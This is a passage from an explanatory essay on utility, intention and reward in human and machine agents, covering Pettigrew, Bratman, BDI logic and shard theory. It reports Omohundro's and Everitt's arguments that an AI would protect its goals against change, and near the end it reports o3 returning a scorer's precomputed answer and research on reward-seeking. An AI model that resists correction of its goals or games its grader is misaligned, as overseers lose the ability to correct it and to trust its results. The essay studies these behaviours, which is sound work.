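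The averages also assume that Aneri's selves measure utility in the same units, but separate utility functions have separate scales. Halving all the future police officer's utilities would turn the 11 into 5.5, and police work would then have the lower average for any *w*. Isaacs objects that ordinary utility theory gives no reason to prefer one scale over the other. Pettigrew answers that people understand their own past selves much better than they understand other people. One might also match the scales using something that both selves seem to value equally, such as a week without toothache, though a very deep change in values may leave few such things.

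Memory is a poor guide to past feelings. Strohmaier and Messerli note that women who have given birth remember that it hurt but often can't recall how the pain felt. If Aneri can't accurately remember how much she used to enjoy something, she will struggle to compare that enjoyment with what she feels now.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to Pettigrew's use of von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to obtain his numbers. The method compares gambles with outcomes that are certain. But someone who becomes a teacher risks turning into a person she now condemns, one who cares more about being accepted by jaded colleagues than about teaching well. Randell argues that facing this risk is part of what makes the job worth doing, much as danger is part of what mountaineers value in a climb. Imagining the outcome as certain removes the risk, so the method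 measures the value of a different job from the one she is considering.

Randell's objection applies only where the risk itself adds or removes value, and many people would prefer a teaching job that couldn't corrupt them. For them, the problem is averaging the values of present and future selves. The jaded teacher's satisfaction counts in favour of becoming her, even though the woman who is choosing finds her contemptible. Pettigrew would let the chooser give no weight to a self with intolerable values, but he admits that this doesn't deal with milder cases, in which a person merely sells out.

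### Working towards a value

In all of these answers, someone compares two finished selves and picks one. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people usually acquire values gradually, and by their own efforts. For example, a student might take a class in classical music because she suspects that the music has something in it she can't yet hear. She can't give her love of the music as a reason, because she doesn't love it yet, and if she wanted only a good grade, she would be missing the point of the class.

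The student seems to face a dilemma. If the new value follows from values she already has, it isn't new. If it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard's solution is that the student acts on a "proleptic reason", which the student herself regards as provisional. Part of this reason appeals to what she already values, such as the chocolate she may have to promise herself for sitting through a symphony. The rest stands in for a value she expects to understand better later. If she got only the chocolate out of the course, she would consider it a failure.

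A utility function has no natural place for such a reason. The student expects to become a better judge of music, and she lets that expectation guide her efforts. She is doing more than predicting a change in her taste, and she isn't maximising her present utility, in which the music counts for little. Callard's view is in this respect close to treating values as estimates, and it faces a similar problem. A police recruit might also describe her growing admiration for conformity as an aspiration, since learning to appreciate something can feel much the same as being talked into it. Callard explains how someone can reason towards a value she doesn't have yet, but that person still needs some way to tell which values deserve the effort.

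### Losing money to one's other selves

Many economists regard changing preferences as irrational because a trader can profit from them. In Pettigrew's example, a woman prefers *Hamilton* to *In the Heights* in the morning and the reverse in the afternoon. In the morning, a trader offers her a free ticket to *In the Heights* or a ticket to *Hamilton* for £5, and she buys the *Hamilton* ticket. In the afternoon, he offers to exchange it for the *In the Heights* ticket for another £5, and she accepts. She has paid £10 for a ticket she could have had for free.

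She would have avoided this if she had been a sophisticated chooser who knew her taste would change. In the morning, she would have foreseen that she would exchange any *Hamilton* ticket by the evening, so she would have taken the free one. The trader makes money only if she fails to foresee the change or to plan for it.

Pettigrew has to answer the objection, because his own theory leads to such reversals. If Aneri always gives extra weight to her present self, her decisions will change over time. A few days into her police training, she prefers a future with some independence at work, but once she has come to value conformity, she prefers one with less. Fixed weights would prevent the reversal, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, and those favoured learning to approve of oppression.

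He replies that a person whom a trader can exploit need not be irrational. If the woman had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have saved £10. But if someone had offered her a free choice in the morning, with no chance to exchange the ticket later, she would then have chosen *In the Heights*, which is the worse choice by her actual morning preferences. No constant preference would serve her better in every situation, as judged by each of her actual preferences.

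Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. He will pay £9 for a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet, and sell for £4 a bet that pays the buyer £10 if Andi is under six feet. Together, these bets lose him at least £5, whatever Andi's height. There are consistent probabilities that would earn him more on average across all the bets he might face, however tall Andi is. We can make this comparison because his winnings are the measure throughout. The woman with the tickets has no such measure, since her morning and afternoon preferences disagree about which choices are good.

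This seems to answer the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't make exploitation harmless. At either time of day, the woman would rather have kept her £10. Anyone who often deals with people who can predict or cause her changes of mind has a practical reason to keep her preferences stable, or at least to foresee how they will change.

### Why an agent may protect its goals

An agent can have a reason to resist change even if no trader is nearby. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and learns that an arsonist could alter its utility function so that it would enjoy burning them. Suppose it would save 100 books if its function stayed the same and burn them all if the function changed. The agent has to decide before the alteration, using its current function, by which the two futures are worth 100 and 0, even though the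 altered agent would enjoy the fire. It will therefore try to stop the arsonist. Omohundro concluded that most advanced AI systems would try to preserve their utility functions.

Tom Everitt and colleagues made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They studied agents that can rewrite their own utility functions, and found that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates its future. If it scores the future with whatever function it will have by then, it will give itself a function that assigns the top score to everything. If it uses its present function but doesn't account for how a new function would change its later actions, it has no reason to avoid a rewrite and may ruin its own plans, as the naive chooser does. If it uses its present function and foresees how a rewrite would change its actions, it protects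 its goals.

The argument needs further assumptions. The agent must care about things that its later behaviour will affect, such as books, and it must not want to have different wants, as Giang does. The change must not bring a separate advantage. Omohundro mentions that an agent might benefit from acquiring a taste for revenge if its rivals could see it, because they would then take its threats seriously. Finally, the agent must not regard its utility function as an estimate of something else. Someone who thinks her values may be mistaken has a reason to welcome a change that she expects to correct them, and so does the student in the music class.

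People sometimes meet these conditions. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He fears he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because she made her promise to the young socialist and the older man can't release her from it. Few people would ask for such a promise to protect their love of concerts. They seem willing to let their future selves decide most matters, and they bind themselves only over the few values they would be ashamed to lose.

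## Can a formal theory represent intention?

The Russian nobleman signed a document because he didn't trust his older self to give the land away, but most plans don't need such a safeguard. Someone decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday, and on Friday she goes, usually without reconsidering. The critics say utility and reward functions leave out this ability to settle a question in advance.

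### What an intention does

Michael Bratman made the case in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). His *Two Faces of Intention* distinguishes the intention to start one's car now from the intention to start it later today. Bratman was most interested in intentions about the future, because they affect how people think long before they act.

The woman who decided on the job in Leeds had ranked it equally with another, say in Bristol. Her decision settles which job she will take and gives her new problems to solve, such as where to live and when to give notice. She fills in her plan as the date gets closer. She turns down a weekly evening class in Bristol without considering how much she would enjoy it, because she can't attend it from Leeds.

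A person can reasonably want to spend Friday evening at a concert and also want to spend it at home, but she makes a mistake if she intends to do both, because intentions have to fit together. Abel and Ho describe a runner whose goals have to fit together in much the same way. She wants to finish the Boston marathon without an injury, so she lengthens her training runs gradually.

### Two bombers

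Bratman's most famous example, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, is about two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to frighten the enemy into surrender by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots know the children will die, and both raids weaken the enemy equally. Many people think Terror Bomber does something worse, but Bratman was mainly interested in the psychological difference between the two pilots.

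Di Nucci objects in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the story leaves too much open, because the two pilots' situations may differ in ways unrelated to intention. We can avoid that problem here by having both pilots drop the same bomb on the same spot. Suppose also that they rank all outcomes alike, with victory good and the deaths bad. Someone who knew only this ranking and the act each pilot chose could not tell which of them meant to kill the children.

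The difference does affect what they do. Bratman imagines that each pilot, while preparing the raid, considers moving some troops elsewhere. The move has military advantages, but it would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it or find another plan, because it conflicts with his intention to kill the children. It doesn't conflict with Strategic Bomber's intentions. Terror Bomber also has to find out when the children are in class, which Strategic Bomber doesn't need to know.

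### A million dollars for an intention

A reward function can give a number to anything that the state records, but Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows why it is difficult to deal with intentions by rewarding them. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she passes, she will be paid in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and may keep the money whether or not she drinks. She isn't allowed to hire a hypnotist or sign a contract that would penalise her for not drinking.

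Say she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. Her payoffs are then:

| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Didn't intend to drink | −$1,000 | $0 |

In both rows she does better by not drinking. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, so she will have no reason to drink, and she can work this out before midnight. But it is hard to see how she could intend to do something she is sure she won't do. She can't get the million dollars, even though she would willingly drink the toxin for it. Kavka concluded that people form intentions for reasons to do the thing intended, and that a reward for merely having the intention is the wrong kind of reason. A resolute chooser would disagree, adopt the plan, drink the toxin and end up with $999,000.

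Kavka had already found a similar problem in nuclear strategy in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. To prevent an attack, a country may need to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would only add to the deaths.

The puzzle is about an agent that deliberates. Such an agent can't choose an intention, as it can an action, just because the payoff is high. Rewards might still produce intentions through training. A training algorithm could strengthen whatever led a machine to hold the plan at midnight, and the machine might come to intend to drink, and then drink.

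### Goals that persist

The best-known formal theory of intention comes from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They built intention out of belief and choice, with the help of a "persistent goal". As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* when three things are true:

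- she has chosen that *p* be true later
- she believes that *p* is not true now
- she will not give up this choice until she believes either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of believing that one is about to do it and then immediately doing it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. A man who means to smash a vase with a hammer, but knocks it over and breaks it while reaching for the hammer, hasn't carried out his intention.

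Under this definition, the woman who wants a flat in Leeds may stop looking only when she has one or concludes that she never will. She would have to keep looking even if the firm withdrew its job offer, which is absurd. Cohen and Levesque therefore also describe a commitment that depends on a further condition, such as still having the job, and that she may drop when she believes the condition no longer holds.

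Munindar Singh found other odd consequences, which Creel and colleagues try to fix. One is that someone who has just knocked on a door can't intend to knock again, because a persistent goal requires her to believe she hasn't yet achieved it, and she believes she has already knocked. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action together with a result. A lumberjack intends his second stroke to make a deeper cut than his first, so after the first stroke he hasn't yet achieved what he intends.

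Singh also noticed that the theory makes success too easy. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever. A woman who never decides that her goal is impossible must therefore eventually believe that she has achieved it. If she is always right about such things, she really has achieved it, even if she did nothing to bring it about. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that people don't put off acting forever, so a committed agent eventually settles on a plan she expects to work.

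### A filling without the pain

A worse problem is that Cohen and Levesque's theory turns side effects into goals. In their theory, an agent can choose only futures she believes possible. If she is certain that having a tooth filled will hurt, it hurts in every future she chooses, so pain becomes one of her goals. They can reply that this goal need not persist, since she would drop it if she came to think the pain was avoidable. But Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, point out that this reply fails for someone who never stops believing that fillings hurt.

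BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff treat all three as basic attitudes, instead of defining intention in terms of the other two. They represent each attitude by a set of possible worlds, and each world has a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The agent believes whatever is true in all her belief worlds, and she intends whatever is true in all her intention worlds. Goals, which are mutually consistent desires that she has chosen, work the same way.

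Each of an agent's belief worlds must contain a goal world, made up of some of its branches, and each goal world must contain an intention world. This stops her from intending what she believes impossible. However, she may also have intention worlds that match nothing she believes. Suppose she is going to the dentist and the filling hurts in all her belief worlds, but in one additional intention world the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. The filling happens in all her intention worlds but the pain doesn't, so she intends the filling and not the pain. She still expects the pain, so she can bring a strong painkiller.

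The solution has a problem that Rao and Georgeff don't discuss. The woman also believes that nobody can fill her tooth without drilling. That belief has the same logical form as her belief about the pain, so adding a similar world lets her intend the filling without intending the drilling. Terror Bomber could likewise intend victory without intending the deaths through which he plans to achieve it. The logic can represent a person who intends the means and not the side effects, but the modeller has to specify which consequences are means and which are side effects.

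Rao and Georgeff can also separate having an intention from keeping it, and describe three ways of keeping one. A blindly committed woman looks for her flat until she believes she has found one. A single-minded woman also stops if she believes finding one has become impossible. An open-minded woman keeps looking only as long as living in Leeds is still one of her goals. Rao and Georgeff particularly like an agent who is open-minded about her ends and single-minded about her means. She might give up on Leeds, but as long as she wants to live there, she doesn't keep rethinking how to find a flat.

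### Would she still do it?

A different approach starts from utility and tries to recover the intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether an agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were certain anyway. They need her utility function and a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and specifies how each depends on the others. Suppose she does *a* when she could have done *b*. She intends to affect an outcome *O* if

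*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it),

where *EU* is expected utility. In other words, once *O* is taken care of, *b* is at least as good.

This definition can tell the two bombers apart. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to each of them, the children's deaths −30, and the risk of flying −5. The raid is worth 100 − 30 − 5 = 65 to both, and staying at the base is worth 0. They differ only in their causal beliefs. Strategic Bomber thinks that the loss of the plant will bring victory, and Terror Bomber thinks that the deaths will. Now make one outcome certain, leave everything else alone, and see what staying at the base would be worth:

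| Certain anyway | Strategic Bomber stays | Terror Bomber stays |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's destruction | 100 | 0 |
| The children's deaths | −30 | 70 |

If the plant were going to blow up anyway, Strategic Bomber would rather stay at the base, since staying would have a utility of 100 and flying 65. If the children were going to die anyway, he would still fly. He therefore intends to destroy the plant but doesn't intend the deaths. Terror Bomber would stay at the base if the children were going to die anyway, since staying would have a utility of 70 and flying 65, but he would still fly if the plant were going to blow up anyway. He therefore intends the deaths, although he dislikes them as much as Strategic Bomber does. Unlike the BDI logic, the definition doesn't require anyone to specify which outcomes are means.

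An agent can intend several outcomes of a single act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him and going to jail is worth −200. If his chance of going to jail is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If Rufus's death were certain anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. The same is true of Sibella's death, so testing each death separately suggests that he intends neither. The full definition therefore lets several outcomes be certain together. If both deaths were certain, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends both. To exclude side effects, the definition also requires the set of outcomes to be minimal, which means that making only some of them certain would not have changed his choice.

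The answers depend on how the modeller describes the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, she counts as intending the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she counts as intending his death. Jonathan Bennett had similarly pointed out that terror bombing would work just as well if the victims only looked dead until the war was over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence, and suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. That seems right, but it requires the modeller to know how the agent thinks about what she is doing.

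What an agent intends also depends on the alternative to *a*. In another example from the paper, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her.

### Testing machines for intentions

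*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition and applies it to AI systems. One fault it corrects appears in the case of a video recommender that is rewarded whenever its user keeps watching. The best outcome for the system is that she falls asleep with the app on, but it can't cause that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the intended result with the best one the agent considers possible, so by their definition the system intends her to keep watching only in the case where she falls asleep. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent believes that its choice affects that outcome.

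Nobody can easily read a machine's utilities or causal beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which the experimenter makes an outcome certain and watches whether the machine changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent would act optimally after any such intervention and departs from its usual behaviour only to gain utility. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, if at all.

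They begin with agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course, and so passed the test for intending to get the coin.

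Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys, as expected of an agent that intends the means to its end.

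In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, which was all it was supposed to do. Language models react to small differences in wording, so this could happen in almost any such test. A handful of conversations can therefore illustrate the method but can't establish what GPT-4 intended.

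*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used a related method on newer models. Its results are evidence about what a model is trying to achieve when it acts, but not evidence that the model has decided what to do later.

### Are intentions only stored plans?

The causal definitions have the same gap. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. On the evening the woman decides on Leeds, she hasn't acted yet. Another woman could have the same utilities and the same beliefs about jobs and cities, but decide on Bristol. Nothing in their utilities or causal models would distinguish them. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures commitment because it applies to policies, which also cover an agent's later decisions. But moving to Leeds and moving to Bristol are equally good policies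 here, so a modeller has to specify which one she adopted, and the definition doesn't explain why she should stick to it tomorrow.

Defenders of utility can answer that an intention is just a stored plan, which saves a limited mind from working everything out again. There is a good deal of truth in this, and Bratman himself helped develop the idea. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, designed an agent whose plans largely serve to limit further reasoning. Defenders who reduce intentions to stored plans go further and add that an agent with unlimited time to think would need no intentions, since it could pick the best action afresh at every moment. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, also thinks philosophers have given intentions too large a role in the theory of rationality, and wants to return the main role to actions.

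Saving effort can't be the only purpose of intentions, because unlimited thinking would not break a tie. If the woman compared the jobs perfectly every morning, she would always find them equal. She might look at flats in Leeds on Monday and in Bristol on Tuesday, and never move. Paying a deposit in Leeds would break the tie, but a flat there is worth having only if she is going to live there. Even a deposit may not settle the matter for the would-be clarinettist, because her options have no exact ranking. An ideal maximiser could follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the first option on the list. That rule would serve some of the purposes of an intention, but it would be an addition to the utility function.

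One could also try to put the decision into the utility function by giving the woman a small bonus for sticking to what she has decided, much as the diner's reward came to include her last meal. But then she would have a reason to make pointless decisions to collect the bonuses. She sticks to Leeds because she regards the question as closed, not because she values sticking to it in that way.

So utility and reward functions alone cannot represent intention, though other formal theories can. Adding causal beliefs is often enough to recover what someone means to achieve by an act, as with the bombers, but not what she has decided to do next year. A BDI logic can represent that decision directly, and an engineer can give a machine a store of plans. A machine trained on reward may develop such a store without anyone designing it, but the plans would then be in what the machine has learned, not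 in its reward function.

None of these theories explains well when an agent should reconsider a decision. Rao and Georgeff leave the topic for later work, and the modeller chooses which of their three kinds of commitment an agent has. The obvious rule, to reconsider whenever it would be worthwhile, would require the woman to estimate how much better Bristol might turn out to be, which is the work she avoided by deciding on Leeds.

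## Is reward imposed from outside, or do agents form values of their own?

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent acting on its environment and the environment sending back a reward. This makes reward appear to come from outside the agent. It is one source of the objection that reward functions impose goals on an agent, whereas people's values form within them.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an animal's reward signal comes from inside the animal, even though the standard reinforcement learning diagram shows it coming from the "environment". The box marked "agent" stands only for the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the animal's body. The mechanism that issues the reward, which Barto calls the critic, is part of the animal's own nervous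 system. When a hungry child eats a biscuit, the biscuit comes from outside her, but her brain produces the reward signal, which would be weaker if she had just had lunch.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, whether it is working for food or playing. So we can't use the signal's source to distinguish extrinsic motivation, which aims at a separate result, from intrinsic motivation, in which the activity is its own reward. The psychologist Harry Harlow argued for intrinsic motivation in 1950, after watching rhesus monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles that earned them nothing.

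Clark Hull's older theory traced all motivation to bodily needs. According to Hull, a monkey could come to enjoy puzzles only because puzzles had been paired with something like food. But babies explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned many such associations. The appeal of exploring also doesn't fade without food, as a learned association would. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity and play are built-in rewards, just as food is.

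### Who chooses the reward?

An animal's rewards come from inside it, but the animal didn't choose them. Singh and colleagues describe the choice as a search for an "optimal reward". A fitness function *F* gives a score to an agent's whole life, for example the number of its offspring. The optimal reward function is the *r* that maximises

E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the life of an agent that learns from *r* in an environment drawn at random, and E is the average over such lives. Evolution does something like this search for animals, and a designer can do it for machines. The agent itself learns only from *r* and never receives *F*.

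One might expect the best reward to be fitness itself, but Singh and colleagues found otherwise in a simulation. An agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the corners. Closed boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the very next step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version there was no food at all for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and these were the best ones:

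| | Best reward based only on eating | Best reward overall |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten | 0.5 | 0.5 with both boxes open, 0.3 with one |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, anything else | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Under the second function, a hungry agent earned more reward by opening boxes than by doing anything else, even when the boxes were empty. So it spent its early life running between the boxes and opening them, and knew its way around by the time the food appeared. The agent whose reward depended only on eating mostly waited beside one box. Under some other reward functions, the agent played too much, keeping both boxes open even more of the time but neglecting to eat.

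The simulated agent plays for the sake of playing, although the search selected its reward function because play leads to meals. Something similar is presumably true of children. The objection that rewards are imposed from outside therefore applies to people too. Nobody chooses to enjoy sugar or dislike pain, so if people's values were their own only when they had chosen the rewards behind them, nobody would have values of their own. Still, an engineer has aims for a machine and can adjust its reward until the machine serves them, while evolution has no aims and can't revise a person's reward signals during their lifetime.

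### Reward as the relief of a need

Neither of these accounts explains how a body might calculate a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the levels that a body has to regulate, such as its temperature and blood glucose. Each has a set-point *s*, the ideal level, and a current level *h*. The animal's drive is its overall distance from the set-points:

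*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*).

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

The model fits animal behaviour best when *n* is greater than *m* and both are greater than 1. If *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and only one level is too low, the drive is the square of the shortfall. A rat that is 3 units short of glucose then has a drive of 9. A meal that supplies 1 unit reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. A second, identical meal reduces it from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. If the rat had also been 3 units short of water, its drive would have been √(81 + 81), or about 12.7, before the first meal and √(16 + 81), or about 9.8, after it. The reward would then have been 2.9 instead of 5, because food is less rewarding to an animal that is also very thirsty. The same fixed function therefore gives different rewards for the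 same meal, depending on how hungry and thirsty the rat is.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted distance from the set-points. Discounting is essential to this result. Suppose a rat with a drive of 0 goes hungry until its drive is 9, and then recovers. Its rewards are −9 and 9, which sum to 0, so without discounting it does no worse than a rat that was never hungry. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and the recovery one step later, the total is −9 + 8.1 = −0.9, so the rat has a reason to avoid going hungry.

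The model can also explain how animals prepare for a need that hasn't arisen yet. Alcohol lowers body temperature. When experimenters gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, the drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward likewise learned to warm itself at the signal, because a smaller drop in temperature is a smaller punishment.

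This partly answers Hamidi and Deacon, who object that bodily needs are limits to respect, not amounts to add up. The formula treats every need as a level to stay close to. But it still combines hunger and thirst into one number, so relief from one can partly make up for the other.

Brain recordings support the idea that reward depends on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports on dopamine neurons, which play a large part in learning from reward. These neurons became less active than usual when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste made the neurons fire even more than sugar had. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's approach to such signals.

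### Wanting what was always unpleasant

In these recordings the rats tasted the salt, but Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, asked whether rats would want salt before they had ever enjoyed it. They trained 12 rats with levers that came out of the wall of a cage. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

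After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the hormonal signals of a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been short of sodium before. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats approached, sniffed, gripped and gnawed it the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Later that day they tasted the salt again and now liked it, but this didn't make the lever any more attractive. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal.

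In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the agent stores a value for each thing it encounters and updates it by experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. Suppose that training had brought the value of the salt lever down to −5. On the morning of the test it would still have been −5, because nothing had happened to change it. Seeing the lever without any salt could only have raised it towards 0. It could not have become positive until a rat had tasted the salt and enjoyed it, and the rats approached the lever before that. Storing separate values for different sodium levels wouldn't help either, because the rats had no experience of the lever at low sodium, and all their experience at normal levels was bad.

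The rats must instead have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and their brains must have worked out the value of that taste from their current need. Robinson and Berridge describe this with the model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the brain adds log κ to the learned value. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value does not change. If the lack of sodium raises log κ to 8, a lever with a learned value of −5 gets a value of 3. The formula describes the reversal more than it explains it. A general boost of 8 would also have made the third lever attractive, but the rats ignored that lever, so κ has to be specific to salt.

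The experiment refutes the idea that wanting always reflects past reward, but it doesn't rule out a fixed reward function. Keramati and Gutkin's function gives salt a negative reward when sodium is normal and a positive one when sodium is low. A rat that could apply this function to a taste it expected, not just one it had received, would behave as these rats did.

Rats don't always manage this. In other experiments, rats that were short of sodium for the first time had to taste salt in that state before they would repeat actions that had previously brought them salt. Robinson and Berridge suspect that a distinctive cue, such as the lever, makes the difference. But Barto describes rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry, and ran more slowly as soon as the experimenters tested them on a full stomach. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes tries to reconcile such results in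 *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*.

### How values could grow out of reward

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, tries to explain how simple rewards could lead to values like a father's devotion to his daughter, not just to cravings like the one for salt. It builds on Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, without becoming the agent's goal.

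Genes shape a brain before it has learned anything, so they can't attach a reward directly to the idea of justice or of one particular child, but they can attach rewards to simple things such as sugar and warmth. When a baby happens to grab some juice and drinks it, the sugar strengthens whatever in her brain led her to grab the juice. The result is a "shard", a learned influence on her decisions that is active in certain situations, at first only when juice is in front of her. Once she can plan, the shard makes her favour plans she expects to end in juice. Other shards form around her friends, her family and her work, and her decisions are a compromise among all these shards.

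In this theory, the shards are her values, and they concern juice and friends, not reward. She may refuse a drug because she foresees that it would be rewarding enough to crowd out the things she cares about now. Omohundro's book-loving agent resisted the arsonist for much the same reason.

Byrnes gives innate drives a larger and more lasting role. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce reward throughout life, responding both to what happens and to what the rest of the brain expects. On his account, the salt lever made the rats expect salt, and circuits that register sodium reacted to that expectation. He thinks people also have innate social drives, which would help explain why they care about others' approval and suffering. In his view, learned desires remain tied to these drives, so a wish to see a friend may fade if her company stops being rewarding.

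The salt experiment supports Byrnes on this point. Past rewards had given the rats no tendency to approach the salt lever, and experience had taught them to avoid it. But appetite for salt is a simple case with an obvious biological purpose. It is much less clear how far innate drives continue to control something like a commitment to socialism, and neither theory has been tested as directly on human values.

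John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that people treat reward as evidence about their values. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's view of the brain's reward signals. A woman who tries pottery and enjoys it has learned something about what she values. If she found out that someone had drugged her tea, she would no longer take her enjoyment as a sign that she valued pottery, just as she would ignore a thermometer held over a flame.

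If reward merely strengthened behaviour, she would be more likely to do pottery again, whatever she believed about the tea. Addiction suggests that reward does work partly this way. Many addicts know exactly why the drug feels good and wish they didn't want it, but still crave it. The evidential view better explains why they can disown the craving.

However, it isn't obvious what fact the woman's enjoyment of pottery is evidence for. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, whom readers can learn about and be wrong about even though he doesn't exist. But an author decided what Harry Potter is like. If a person's values are only what her own mind infers from its rewards, it is hard to say what would make the inference wrong.

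### When the score becomes the goal

All three accounts imply that an agent can learn from reward and still care about things other than reward. But trained AI systems sometimes pursue the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it.

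Cheating alone doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, since it could come from a habit of getting tests to pass, which would also be a shard. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives better evidence that snapshots of o3 partly sought reward, because its experiment used invented documents to vary what they believed their grader preferred.

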